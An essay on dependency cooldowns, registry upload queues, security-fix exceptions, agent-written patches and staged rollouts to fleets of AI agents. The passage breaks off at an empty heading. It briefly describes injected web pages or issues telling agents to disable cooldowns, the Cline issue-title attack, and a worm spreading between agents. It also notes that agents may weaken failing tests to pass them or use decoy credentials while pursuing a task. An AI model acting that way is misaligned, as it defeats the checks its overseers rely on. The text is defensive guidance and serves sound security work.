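The programmer Cal Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait use everyone else as unpaid testers. If the others get hacked, somebody notices, and the registry removes the malware before the wait is over. After the LiteLLM attack, Trend Micro openly told readers to let somebody else's machines test new releases for malware first.

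William Woodruff, who argued early on for cooldowns, replied that people who wait rely mainly on security companies, which earn money by finding malware quickly. Brockmeier (2026) reports both sides in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*. The disagreement is partly about facts, so the known attacks can help settle it.

| Attack | Who is known to have detected it first | Who raised the first report or alarm |
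|---|---|---|
| axios | Socket's scanner | Another axios maintainer |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Security companies' scanners | Probably the FutureSearch engineer, a victim |
| telnyx | Security companies and researchers | Not published |
| chalk and debug | Aikido's scanner | Not clear |
| TanStack | An outside researcher | The same researcher |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | LiteLLM's staff | LiteLLM's staff |
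| Nx | A user | The same user |
| XZ Utils | An engineer who noticed slow logins | The same engineer |

Security companies or researchers were the first to detect five of the eight. Several found telnyx independently, including the security company JFrog, whose scanners detected it, according to *TeamPCP strikes again* (Korolevski, 2026). Woodruff is therefore mostly right about detection, though scanners may have flagged Nx before its user did, without anyone publishing the time.

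Paterson has a better case about reporting. Scanners had already caught the LiteLLM malware, but PyPI's first report probably came from the FutureSearch engineer, after the malware had run. If scanning companies had reported it immediately, PyPI might not have needed victims to report it.

The moral objection to waiting is weaker. Waiting doesn't make early installation more dangerous for those who choose it. One reader of Brockmeier's article pointed out that, by the same reasoning, it would be wrong to use a stable release and leave others to find the bugs in newer ones.

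### Making the registry wait instead

Paterson's alternative is an upload queue. Developers would send a release to the registry as they do now, but the registry would hold it for a few days before anyone could install it by default. Meanwhile, scanners could examine it, volunteers could test it, and anyone could see what had changed.

The queue would protect people who have never heard of cooldowns and cover the one-off installations that a project's settings miss. It would also make stolen credentials less useful. The registry could tell all of a package's maintainers that a release was waiting, and in most attacks at least one of them would have known it was unauthorised.

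An upload queue works only if scanners find malware without help from victims, as Woodruff argues, because nobody can install a release while it waits. A queue would probably have stopped the axios malware, which a scanner caught, but it might have let through the XZ Utils backdoor, which somebody found while using the software.

Existing systems differ in what they hold back and for whom:

| System | Wait | Who can install during the wait | What can shorten it |
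|---|---|---|---|
| Debian, a version of Linux | 2 to 10 days before a package enters the "testing" edition | Users of the "unstable" edition | A more urgent label, set by the uploader |
| gem.coop, a community-run server for Ruby packages | 48 hours | People who use a server without the delay | Switching to such a server |
| npm staged publishing | Until a maintainer approves | Nobody through a normal installation | Immediate approval |
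| npm malware scan | Usually about 5 minutes | Nobody | Nothing that a publisher controls |

People who choose Debian's unstable edition get packages first, so they act as volunteer testers during the wait. The wait was still too short to expose the XZ backdoor.

npm's staged publishing has no minimum wait. A build server can upload a release without the second login factor that approval requires, according to InfoQ (2026). Any maintainer who can publish the package can also approve a release, GitHub explains, so attackers need to control only one such person's account and second factor. The feature also doesn't cover a package's very first release. It is a good defence against a stolen token if that token can't publish directly, but it gives scanners no guaranteed time.

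npm's malware scan is closer to an upload queue, though a very short one. A somewhat longer hold could help a lot if npm also listened to outside scanners. Scanners flagged the axios malware within 7 minutes and a malicious LiteLLM release within 23, and Endor Labs identified the telnyx malware within three hours. A hold of a few hours might therefore have stopped all three, without the delay of several days that Paterson proposes.

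PyPI also plans a form of staging that would let maintainers test a release at a private address before making it public. Hopper expects it in 2027. As with npm's version, maintainers would decide when to publish.

Paterson also wants queues for the instructions that AI agents share. Paterson's project, Soapstones, is a public memory where agents record how to do things. It needs moderators to check for malicious instructions, and each agent's owner to check for passwords or API keys before the agent uploads anything. An ordinary package queue might need the owner's check too, but only if an agent writes the release.

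### What a queue would cost

A queue delays fixes as well as malware. It could make a security flaw more dangerous, because attackers can compare the waiting release with the old one and work out what it fixes. A commenter on Brockmeier's article noted that language models now make this quick. A user with a cooldown can make an exception and install the fix at once, but a strict queue leaves everyone exposed until the registry makes an exception.

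The registry could show waiting releases only to approved scanners. That would give up the public review that Paterson wants, and it would achieve little for open-source projects whose fixes are already visible on GitHub.

Developers who maintain several packages would also work more slowly. Suppose someone adds a feature to one package, and three others have to adopt it one after another. If each release waits two days before anyone can use it, the last one reaches users after eight days instead of the same afternoon.

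Another commenter suggested letting people install a release during its waiting period if they ask for that exact version. This would solve most of the problem for developers, but AI agents would still be exposed, because they sometimes follow whatever install instructions they find on a web page, and an attacker's page could include the version number.

Registries would also need someone to run the queue. Paterson points out that Debian has managed one for decades, and suggests that registries charge companies for a faster review, in which the automatic checks still run but a person shortens the wait. A central queue would save work overall, since a few registries would do what millions of projects now have to set up for themselves. Woodruff agrees that queues would be better than cooldowns, but thinks it would be hard to take away instant publication now that developers are used to it.

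### Company proxies that hold only suspicious releases

A company that doesn't want to delay every update can put a filter between its machines and the public registry. The filter lets ordinary releases through, holds suspicious ones for review and blocks known malware. Sonatype, Socket and GitHub all sell one.

Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues for this approach because age is a poor guide to whether a release is safe, and a blanket delay also holds back useful fixes. It adds that developers will look for ways around security rules that slow them down too much. Sonatype's product rates how unusual each new version looks and automatically releases held packages once they appear safe.

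Holding only the releases that a filter flags could delay far fewer harmless updates than a cooldown does. If a company installs 500 new releases a week, a three-day cooldown delays every one that is under three days old. A filter with the false-alarm rates of IntelGuard or GuardDog would hold only about 7 to 12 harmless ones.

However, any malware the filter misses gets in immediately. IntelGuard missed 6% of the malware in the test, which didn't include commercial filters. Sonatype reports that its own tools stopped the LiteLLM malware, but one success reported by the seller doesn't show how often those tools fail.

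A cooldown can block some of the malware that a filter misses, and Sonatype itself recommends a short one as a fallback. A one-day cooldown missed 12% of the malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro studied. If a filter missed 6% of malware and its misses were unrelated to the cooldown's, less than 1% would get past both. In practice the figure would be higher, because malware that one company's scanner misses may well get past the others too and so stay up for longer.

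Anyone choosing a filter should check that it holds each release until the scan is complete. If it lets a release through and sends a warning later, an AI agent may already have run any malware in it. Only a person should be able to override the hold, not the agent that requested the package.

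## Letting urgent security fixes through

A cooldown holds back security fixes as well as malware. If attackers can already use a flaw, a company that waits three days to install the fix gives them three more days to use it. Vishal Agarwal, an executive quoted by ReversingLabs, says "patch fast" and "pin tight" are in structural conflict, and that the right choice depends on what each dependency can reach. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends fixing the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days, so a three-day cooldown could use up all of that time.

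### How soon attackers exploit a disclosed flaw

Published estimates run from minus seven days to 80 days because they measure different things. Most start from a flaw's CVE, its entry in a shared public catalogue. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives figures from the security company VulnCheck. *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) gives figures from another company, Rapid7, and *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives Rapid7's figures for the third quarter of 2026. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) collects estimates from Google's Mandiant.

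| Data | Time measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | CVE publication to first evidence of exploitation | Median 120 days in 2025, 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
| Rapid7, 2025 | Publication to CISA's list of exploited flaws | Median down from 8.5 days to 5 |
| Rapid7, third quarter of 2026 | Disclosure to exploitation, severe flaws only | Average 3 days, 71% within a week |
| Mandiant | Patch to first exploitation | 63 days in 2018–19, an estimated −7 in 2025 |

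VulnCheck's median is long because it includes old flaws that attackers have only just started to use. Mandiant's average is negative because attackers exploited many flaws before a patch existed. All four figures cover only flaws that attackers exploited, so none shows how likely attackers are to exploit a new one.

The counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) are more useful for setting a cooldown. Of the 495 flaws first seen exploited in that half-year, attackers had used 116 by the day of CVE publication and another 75 within the next 31 days. In all of 2025 the figures were 256 and 80. The half-year therefore had almost as many flaws first exploited in the month after publication as all of 2025, while exploitation on or before the day of publication became slightly less frequent. Counting both groups together, Garrity finds early exploitation steady, at roughly 200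 flaws in the half-year.

Google's figures also suggest that attackers are exploiting more flaws that already have a patch. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that Google saw 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The number of exploited zero-days, which attackers use before the software's maker knows about them, rose from 8 a month to 11. If the totals include those zero-days, the number of other exploited flaws, for which a prompt update helps most, rose from about 2.6 a month to 6.6.

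### Over 100,000 flaws, few of them exploited

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that the number of flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November. In September, experts had projected 96,000 for the whole year, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. The total counts catalogue entries, including flaws in routers and website plugins that no package installer would update.

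VulnCheck's often-quoted figure of 1.4% is the number of flaws first seen exploited in a period divided by the number published in the same period. The two groups only partly overlap, because 148 of the 495 exploited flaws were more than a year old. The figure is therefore not the chance that attackers will use a flaw published today.

Following the flaws published in one period works better for that. The 1.4% implies that about 35,000 appeared in the first half of 2026, and attackers used roughly 200 of them, or about 0.6%, within 31 days. According to VulnCheck's *2026 Exploit Intelligence Report* (2026), attackers exploited about 1% of the flaws published in 2025 by the end of that year. Google's figure for 2026 is 0.23%, probably because Google counts fewer cases as exploitation. All these shares will rise, because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication.

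The average doesn't apply to every flaw, though. Of the 43 severe flaws in Rapid7's third-quarter data, attackers could exploit 34 without a login or any action by a user. A flaw like that on a server open to the internet is much more urgent than a typical flaw in the catalogue. Companies that run AI agents may have several such servers. Google counted over 1,500 flaws disclosed in AI-related software in 2026, half of them in frameworks for building agents, such as Flowise and Langflow.

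### What AI-written exploits change

AI agents can now do much of the skilled work of comparing a patch with the old version and writing an exploit for the flaw it fixes.

On August 27, 2026, PaperCut published an advisory about flaws in its print-management software. GreyNoise's *AI Orchestrated Campaign Against PaperCut NG/MF* describes how one attacker started with an empty folder on August 31, downloaded the advisory and the versions from before and after the patch, and had AI agents compare them. The attacker broke into a victim's server just under four hours after starting, then began the main campaign the next morning and broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. By the evening of September 2, the campaign had reached at least 395.

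A company that installed the patch after three days would have finished the day before this attacker began. One that waited a week would have been exposed throughout the campaign. But even waiting three days was risky, because other attackers were already exploiting the flaws when PaperCut released the patch, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*.

Other cases were at least as fast. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that mass attacks on PHP2Shell, a flaw in the programming language PHP, began shortly after the patches came out. Amazon had seen a first attempt four days before disclosure. Attackers may not need to study a patch to find an exploit. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose agents used a rough idea of the flaw to find an exploit well before the public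 patch.

The wider data show a smaller effect so far. Attackers used AI in their operations in 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked, and people still chose the targets. VulnCheck found that much of the AI-generated exploit code published in 2025 didn't work or was fake. The flaws that AI finds don't seem unusually likely to attract attackers either, since 14 of 1,061 (1.3%) had confirmed exploitation. AI has shortened the time attackers need to exploit a flaw they have picked, but they still don't use most of the flaws available.

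### Choosing the delay

In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) weighed the risk of installing a faulty patch against the risk of a break-in through the unpatched flaw. The first risk falls as other people try the patch, while the second rises. They considered faulty patches, not malicious ones. Of 112 patches from 1999 to 2001, the makers had to revise or withdraw 20, and in half of those cases a problem took more than 17 days to become public.

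Their rule was to install the patch as soon as:

p_fail(t) ≤ C × p_breach(t)

Here p_fail is the chance that the patch is bad, p_breach is the chance of a break-in without it, t is the time since its release, and C is the cost of a break-in divided by the cost of a bad patch. Because p_breach is hard to estimate, they suggested installing patches after 10 or 30 days, when the discovery of faults slowed. Attackers now exploit severe flaws after three days on average, so neither delay suits an urgent fix. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams, among others, later built richer economic models of the same trade-off.

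Beattie and colleagues say that total risk is lowest where the two costs are equal, but that isn't generally true. Suppose a release carries an expected loss of $100 today that falls by $1 a day, and waiting costs $10 a day. The two costs are equal after about nine days, yet every one of those days costs more than it saves. The best delay is the one that minimises the sum:

L(d) = m × S(d) × A + h × d × B

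- d is the delay in days.
- m is the chance that the release is malicious.
- S(d) is the chance that a malicious release is still available, and undetected, after d days.
- A is the loss from installing a malicious release.
- h is the chance per day that attackers break in through the flaw.
- B is the loss from such a break-in.

### A worked example

Only some of these numbers come from data:

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
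|---|---|---|
| m | 1 in 10,000 | Assumed |
| S(d) | 12% after 1 day, 2.4% after 3 or 7 days | Santos-Grueiro's 41 malicious releases |
| A and B | $1 million each | Assumed |
| Waiting for an ordinary update | $1 a day | Assumed, for late bug fixes and unannounced repairs |
| h, average recorded flaw | About 1 in 550,000 | VulnCheck's 0.6% exploited within a month, and an assumed 1% chance that attackers then hit this company that month |
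| h, severe internet-facing flaw | 1 in 1,000 | Assumed |

The value of m is an informed guess. In the year to August 2026, package worms infected roughly 4,000 releases and npm received about 11 million, a ratio of about 1 in 3,000. Many of the infected packages belonged to a few companies' own products, so the chance that a typical update is infected is probably lower.

The formula gives these expected losses:

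| Delay | Ordinary update | Fix for an average flaw | Fix for a severe internet-facing flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 day | $13 | $14 | $1,012 |
| 3 days | $5 | $8 | $3,002 |
| 7 days | $9 | $15 | $7,002 |

Of these delays, three days is best for both an ordinary update and a fix to an average recorded flaw, so the word "security" in a release note isn't enough reason to skip the cooldown. But the company should install the fix for the internet-facing flaw at once.

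Waiting one day removes 88% of the risk from a malicious release. It is therefore better than not waiting if:

h × B < 0.88 × m × A

With the assumed losses and m, delaying the fix would be better only if the chance of a break-in were below about 1 in 11,400 a day. The assumed chance of 1 in 1,000 could therefore be 11 times too high without changing the answer. For PaperCut, the real chance was probably far higher than 1 in 1,000. The attacker's list had 1,005 addresses on the first day and grew later, and at least 440 servers were broken into within three days.

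Four changes to the assumptions can reverse one of the answers:

- The release is much more likely to be malicious. During an active worm, a company might put the chance at 1 in 100 for a publisher that installs many infected packages. Installing the internet-facing fix at once would then carry an expected loss of $10,000, compared with $2,220 after one day.
- The machine is much more valuable than the server at risk. If malware on a build server with publishing credentials would cost $20 million, waiting a day costs $1,244 and not waiting costs $2,000. The company could still install the fix at once on the exposed server, if that server holds no such credentials.
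- The company can close the hole another way. If a firewall rule or turning off a feature cuts the chance of a break-in to 1 in 100,000 a day, a one-day wait costs $22 instead of $1,012.
- Nobody is looking at the package. If malware in an obscure package stays up for 209 days on average, as it did in the study of 174 older packages, each day of waiting saves less than 50 cents. That is less than the assumed $1 cost even for an ordinary update, so the company should inspect the package instead.

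### A procedure for exceptions

An exception should let in one release for one reason. The procedure has five steps:

1. Match the release to an advisory. It should name the package, the installed version as affected and the new version as fixed, and it should appear in a database that the package's publisher doesn't control. Then check that attackers can reach the flaw on this machine. If they can't, the normal cooldown applies.
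2. Take the lowest fixed version. If the advisory says that 1.4.2 fixes the flaw and 1.4.3 came out an hour ago, install 1.4.2. It may already be older than the cooldown, in which case no exception is needed.
3. Inspect the difference between the installed files and the new ones, as the registry serves them. A security fix is often short. A new install script, a new dependency, scrambled text or an unfamiliar web address is a reason to stop.
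4. Install the release in isolation, on a machine with no credentials and no network access except to the registry. Run the project's tests and leave the program running for a few minutes, because malware may contact its server late, as it did in telnyx.
5. Let the exception expire. It should name the exact version and end when the release would have passed the cooldown anyway.

The cooldown should still apply to everything the exempted release depends on. A company that had exempted the poisoned axios release but not its dependencies would still have blocked the malware, which was in a dependency published only 23 minutes before the release.

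Some tools make narrow exceptions easy. The Python installer uv has a setting called exclude-newer-package that overrides the cooldown limit for a single package, and Willison lists it among uv's cooldown options. Setting it to a moment just after the fixed version's upload lets that version in and keeps later ones out. Somebody has to remove the override afterwards, or it will also block the next security fix.

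If an update bot exempts security fixes from its cooldown, the installer needs a matching exception. Dependabot's cooldown doesn't delay its security updates, so it may propose a fix within minutes. If the installer has a strict cooldown, the build will fail until somebody grants an exception or the wait ends.

The inspection also has to be quick. In the worked example, the new release carries an expected loss of $100, while the open flaw costs $1,000 a day, or about $42 an hour. Even a perfect inspection would save only $100, so it justifies at most 2.4 hours of delay. An inspection that takes an hour and catches 80% of malware saves $80 and costs $42. Waiting until Monday morning to inspect the release would cost far more than the inspection could save.

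### How attackers could abuse the fast lane

If everyone delays ordinary releases and installs security fixes immediately, attackers have a reason to make malware look like a security fix. They could do this in several ways:

- Invent a flaw. An attacker who controls a maintainer's GitHub account can publish an advisory on the project's own page and name the malicious release as the fix.
- Follow a real advisory. While people are rushing to update, someone with a stolen publishing token uploads the next version and calls it a correction to the first fix.
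- Add malware to a real fix. This takes control of the project's code or build process, as the keyv attackers had.
- Tell an agent that a fix is urgent. A web page or issue could instruct it to turn off the cooldown for a named version.

The database check in the first step helps against an invented flaw, and taking the lowest fixed version defeats the false correction. Malware inside a real fix is the hardest to stop because the advisory is genuine and lists the right version. Only the inspection and the isolated installation can catch it before it reaches a valuable machine.

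William Woodruff replies that an advisory draws scrutiny. Researchers, scanning companies and other attackers compare the new version with the old one, so a security fix is a poor place to hide malware. A false advisory also gives maintainers another chance to notice the attack. None of the attacks with detailed timelines above is known to have used a false advisory.

The reply gives good reason to think such malware would be found quickly, but the fast lane installs releases before anyone has had time to inspect them. PyPI still served a malicious LiteLLM version for about two hours after a scanner had flagged it. Scrutiny protects a company only if the company inspects a release before installing it or its proxy blocks releases that a scanner has flagged. It also works less well for obscure packages, whose advisories few people read.

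Beattie and colleagues remarked in a 2002 footnote that their advice to wait would become much less effective if everyone followed it. The fast lane weakens the cooldown in a different way, because each unnecessary exception adds a machine that attackers can reach immediately. Keeping exceptions rare gives attackers less reason to disguise malicious updates as urgent fixes.

### Agents that write the fix

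For many companies, a three-day cooldown adds little to the time they already take to install a security fix. xm4ch1ne puts the usual time to repair serious flaws at about 48 to 76 days. Tanaka and colleagues cite earlier studies in which many developers didn't know about security advisories or were reluctant to update, and in which projects left a significant portion of Dependabot's security fixes unmerged. An AI agent that prepares the repair on the first day could save much more time than the cooldown adds.

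GitHub's *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation* describes how users can assign a security alert to Copilot, Claude or Codex. The agent reads the advisory, checks how the project uses the package, opens a draft pull request and tries to fix any tests that the update breaks. Several agents can work on the same alert separately so a person can compare their solutions.

This helps most when the fix needs a new major version, because Dependabot could already propose the nearest patched version by a fixed rule but couldn't rewrite the code that the new version breaks. If a package contains malware and no fixed version exists, an agent can also move the project back to the last safe version. That needs no exception to the cooldown, because the old version usually passed it long ago.

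Agents can also check much of their own work. *SoK* (2026), a review of language models in security research, concludes that by November 2026 agents had shown they can find, confirm and patch flaws in real software without human help. Since October 2025, systems such as Google's CodeMender have tested whether their patches remove the cause of a flaw without breaking anything else, and have forwarded only those that passed.

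These checks are imperfect. On a benchmark of real security fixes, a language model's judgments of the patches matched a careful human reading in 85% of cases. GitHub warns that an agent's fix may be incomplete or introduce new problems, and tells users to review every fix. Reviewers should look closely at any changed tests, because an agent can make a failing test pass by weakening it.

A good patch also doesn't make the new package safe. An agent can correctly adapt the project's code to a release that contains malware, and it may install that release when it runs the tests. The agent should therefore work in the same isolated environment as in step 4. It shouldn't be able to merge its own changes or edit the cooldown, because the advisory it reads is text from outside the company, like the issue title in the attack on Cline.

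A person's time is most useful where a decision lets in young code or exposes valuable credentials:

| Change | Who should decide |
|---|---|
| Update to a fixed version older than the cooldown | The agent, if the tests pass and the project allows automatic merging |
| Return to an older version without known flaws | The agent, under the same conditions |
| Firewall rule or disabled feature that is easy to reverse | The agent, within limits set in advance |
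| Release younger than the cooldown | A person, with the advisory and the difference in front of them |
| Any young release on a machine with publishing credentials | A person, after installation elsewhere |

Tanaka and colleagues cite a study in which outside tools automatically merged 8.17% of Dependabot's pull requests, a large enough share to matter. A company that uses such a tool should make it check the release's age before merging. Otherwise, an update that an agent drafts in response to an alert could be installed without anyone seeing it.

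Requiring a person's approval also causes delays at night and at weekends. A company can limit them by keeping someone on call for internet-facing flaws and letting the agent do everything except the approval in advance. If nobody answers within an hour or so, the agent can block access to the vulnerable feature and leave the new release for the person to approve. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) quotes the developer Seth Larson as saying that cooldowns should bring response times "back into the realm of human intervention", which an agent that could approve its own exceptions would undo.

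## Rolling out updates to groups of agents in stages

A bad update can pass a cooldown, a malware scan and a person's inspection. A staged rollout reduces the number of agents that such an update reaches. The company gives each update to a small group of agents first, watches them for a set time, and then either widens the group or goes back to the old version.

### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

The largest IT outage in history came from an update that went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike's security program Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a small file of new detection rules at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, and withdrew it at 05:27. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*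 reports that the file affected 8.5 million Windows computers. That is about 109,000 for each minute the file was available.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the fault. Rules of this type had 21 fields to compare with activity on the computer, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed the mismatch for months because every earlier rule accepted anything in the 21st field, so Falcon never had to read it. When one of the new rules required a specific value there, Falcon tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. The program that checked new rules missed the problem because it was written as if Falcon would supply 21 values.

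CrowdStrike already released Falcon's code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But these precautions didn't cover detection rules, which CrowdStrike classed as configuration data, not code. It sent out 10 to 12 rule updates a day, each to all customers at once, according to TechTarget.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't received it yet, but it couldn't repair those that had crashed and wouldn't restart. It took ten days for about 99% of the usual number of Windows computers to reconnect to CrowdStrike. CIO Dive puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion. Ordinary automatic updating, without any AI agents, spread the file faster than people could stop it.

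Installing the new rules on a few dozen of CrowdStrike's own computers first would almost certainly have exposed the fault, because the crash came soon after a computer loaded them.

### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small test group and then to successively larger groups, or rings, and waits after each step to collect data. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reports that customers can now set different schedules for test systems, workstations and critical machines, or hold their computers at one version of the rules. It also reports that Falcon can recognise when a computer keeps crashing and automatically switch it to a safe mode.

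Microsoft requires the security companies in its partner program to release updates gradually, in rings, and to monitor the results (Microsoft, 2025). On November 17, 2026, it released a Windows platform that lets security programs do some of their work outside the kernel, where a fault is less likely to crash the computer. Microsoft expects Falcon to support the platform in early 2027 (*What's next*).

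CrowdStrike describes the platform as an addition to its kernel protection, so part of Falcon will probably stay in the kernel. According to experts quoted by CIO Dive, a security program outside the kernel may react too slowly to malware that runs only briefly, and malware can switch it off more easily.

### What to stage

CrowdStrike's rules went out without staging because they weren't code. Companies can make the same mistake with an agent's instructions. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns against treating changes to prompts as low-risk for this reason. A company needs to stage six things:

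| Component | How to hold it at one version |
|---|---|
| Packages | A lockfile, or a proxy that offers each group different versions |
| Skills | An internal copy, including any programs the skill downloads later |
| Tool servers | An exact version, with a separate server for each group |
| Agent program | A release channel, or limits on the version |
| Model | An exact model version, if the provider offers one |
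| Standing instructions and permissions | Files that the company reviews and releases like code |

The developer's release channels can help a company stage updates to the agent program. Claude Code's default channel, "latest", delivers each release immediately. According to Anthropic, which develops Claude Code, the "stable" channel delivers a version that is typically about a week old and skips releases with major faults. A company can put its first group on "latest" and enforce "stable" for everyone else.

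According to OpenClaw's *Release channels*, the program has four channels, and switching between them can also change where its plugins come from. Someone who means to test only a new version of the program may therefore also be testing new plugins. A dry run lists the planned changes before any are made.

One line of instructions can make an agent worse, and testing may not show it. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's instructions that limited the length of its messages. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop in one measure of quality, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two other harmful changes from the weeks before. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, and the other contained a bug that made Claude forget its earlier reasoning. Because the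 three changes reached different users at different times, they looked like a vague general decline. A company should therefore change one component at a time so that it knows which one to roll back.

Users on the "stable" channel would probably have avoided the bad instruction, which lasted four days. The bug lasted 15 days, so a week's delay would not have protected them from it unless Anthropic had also held back the affected releases.

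### A rollout step by step

1. Record the exact versions of all six components that are known to work together. AWS calls this the baseline and warns that it isn't simply the previous version, which may be an hour old and unproven.
2. Give the update to the first group and keep everyone else on the baseline.
3. Watch both groups for a set time while they do similar work.
4. Widen the group if it has done enough work and no halt rule has stopped the rollout. If the monitoring data are missing, don't widen it.
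5. Repeat with larger groups, and make the new version the baseline only after it has proved stable.

This is how a company with 3,000 agents might do it. The numbers are invented.

| Stage | Agents on the new version | Agents added | Watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Isolated test agents with no real credentials | 24 hours |
| 2 | 360 | Agents whose work is easy to check and redo | 24 hours |
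| 3 | 1,200 | Ordinary agents | 24 hours |
| 4 | 3,000 | The rest, including any that can publish packages | – |

The stages take three days, or six if a three-day cooldown comes first. The company can save a day by running stage 1 during the cooldown, as long as the test agents hold nothing worth stealing and can't pass anything on. An urgent fix for a server that attackers can reach from the internet can't wait for all four stages.

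Little has been published on staging agent updates, and much of it comes from companies that sell tools for it. AWS recommends starting with 5–10% of an agent's traffic. Telnyx, whose Python package attackers poisoned in March 2026, offers gradual rollouts for its own AI agents. In *Statement 36*, the Australian Digital Transformation Agency asks government agencies to plan how they will roll out and reverse changes to AI systems, and to check that a new version is stable before sending work to it. This guidance mainly concerns agents that become unreliable, not agents that install malware. There seem to be no public figures on how many bad agent updates staged rollouts have caught.

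### How many agents should go first

Suppose each bad installation shows a visible sign, such as a crash, with probability p. One installation shows nothing with probability 1 − p, so n independent installations all show nothing with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one sign, this must be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If p is 1%, the company needs 299 installations.

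| Chance that a bad installation shows a sign | Installations for 95% confidence | Installations for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For small values of p, 3/p is a good approximation for 95% confidence.

The total number of agents doesn't appear in the formula, so a fixed percentage is a poor way to choose the size of the first group. For a company with 40 agents, AWS's 5–10% means two to four agents, which would catch a 1% fault at most 4% of the time. Even updating all 40 would catch it only 33% of the time. Such a company gains more from waiting through a cooldown while scanners and larger users examine the release. For CrowdStrike, a first group of 5% of the affected computers would have meant 425,000 crashes to find a fault that a few dozen computers could have revealed.

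The formula also assumes that the installations are independent. If 299 agents run the same tasks on identical machines, they may all miss the same fault. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases for its new type of rule all accepted anything in the 21st field, so running them on more computers would not have caused a crash.

A decline in quality is harder to detect than a crash, because agents that are working properly also fail sometimes. Suppose agents normally complete 80% of their tasks and a bad instruction lowers this to 77%. The company would have to compare about 2,900 tasks on the new version with 2,900 on the old one to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Busy agents can complete that many tasks, but not in an hour.

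### Decoys for malware that shows no sign

Malware can steal passwords without crashing anything. The poisoned telnyx package kept working normally, so p was close to zero for anyone who watched only for faults. If one theft in 10,000 caused a visible problem, the first group would need about 30,000 agents to be likely to reveal the attack.

A company can raise p with decoy credentials, which look valuable but give no access and alert the security staff when someone tries to use them. People also call these canary tokens, which are different from a "canary" group, the first group in a rollout.

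The software company Grafana Labs had planted thousands of decoys in its code and infrastructure, and in April 2025 one of them set off an alarm. The alarm led staff to a new GitHub build step through which somebody had obtained real tokens, according to Grafana Labs' *Grafana security update* (2025). The company's *Canary tokens* (2025) reports that the investigation found no changes to the company's code and no exposure of customer data. The same kind of decoy also works against malware that collects credentials, although this attack didn't come through a package update.

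Each test machine should have its own decoys, so that an alarm shows which machine leaked. The decoys should go where malware looks, such as .env files and the folders for SSH keys and cloud credentials. The calculation is the same as for crashes. If attackers try the decoys from 5% of infected machines during the watching period, 59 infected machines give a 95% chance of at least one alarm.

Decoy credentials raise an alarm only when a thief tries them, which can happen after a short watching period has ended. In the second attack on LiteLLM, on October 21, 2026, the attackers were testing stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. A one-hour stage could have ended before any alarm. An agent might also find a decoy and try it while looking for a way to finish its task, so staff should check which program used it before they assume a theft.

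Network monitoring can detect malware sending stolen data out. This is difficult with agents that browse the web, because they routinely contact unfamiliar addresses. Test agents should therefore run fixed tasks that need only a known list of addresses, so that any other connection is suspicious. Test agents also have no reason to publish packages, so an attempt to upload one would be a strong sign of a worm.

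### Keeping the groups apart

A first group of 60 agents doesn't limit the damage to 60 if they share a password that opens the other 2,940. In the attack on the coding agent Cline, the weak point was a cache that its build jobs shared. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says that any job in the GitHub repository could reach this cache, even one that didn't use caching. The AI agent that sorted incoming issues had no permission to change code, but it gave attackers a route to the publishing credentials through the cache. Cline has since removed caches from every job that handles such credentials.

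| If groups share | One infected agent could | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Act as any other agent | Separate credentials for each group, limited to its work |
| A cache | Leave a file that another group's job runs | One cache per group, and none for release jobs |
| A repository | Put the new version into everyone's lockfile | Hold the group's changes until the watching period ends |
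| Messages or stored memories | Pass on malicious instructions | No messages to other groups, and no writing to shared memory |

The risk from messages is specific to AI agents, because a conventional program doesn't normally act on a request in a message. The worm that Zhang and colleagues tested spread through agents acting on such requests.

Agents that regularly pass work to each other should be in the same group, since separating them would stop the work. But agents in the same team are likely to run into the same faults, so 300 agents in ten teams give less evidence about an update than 300 that work independently.

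### When to halt automatically

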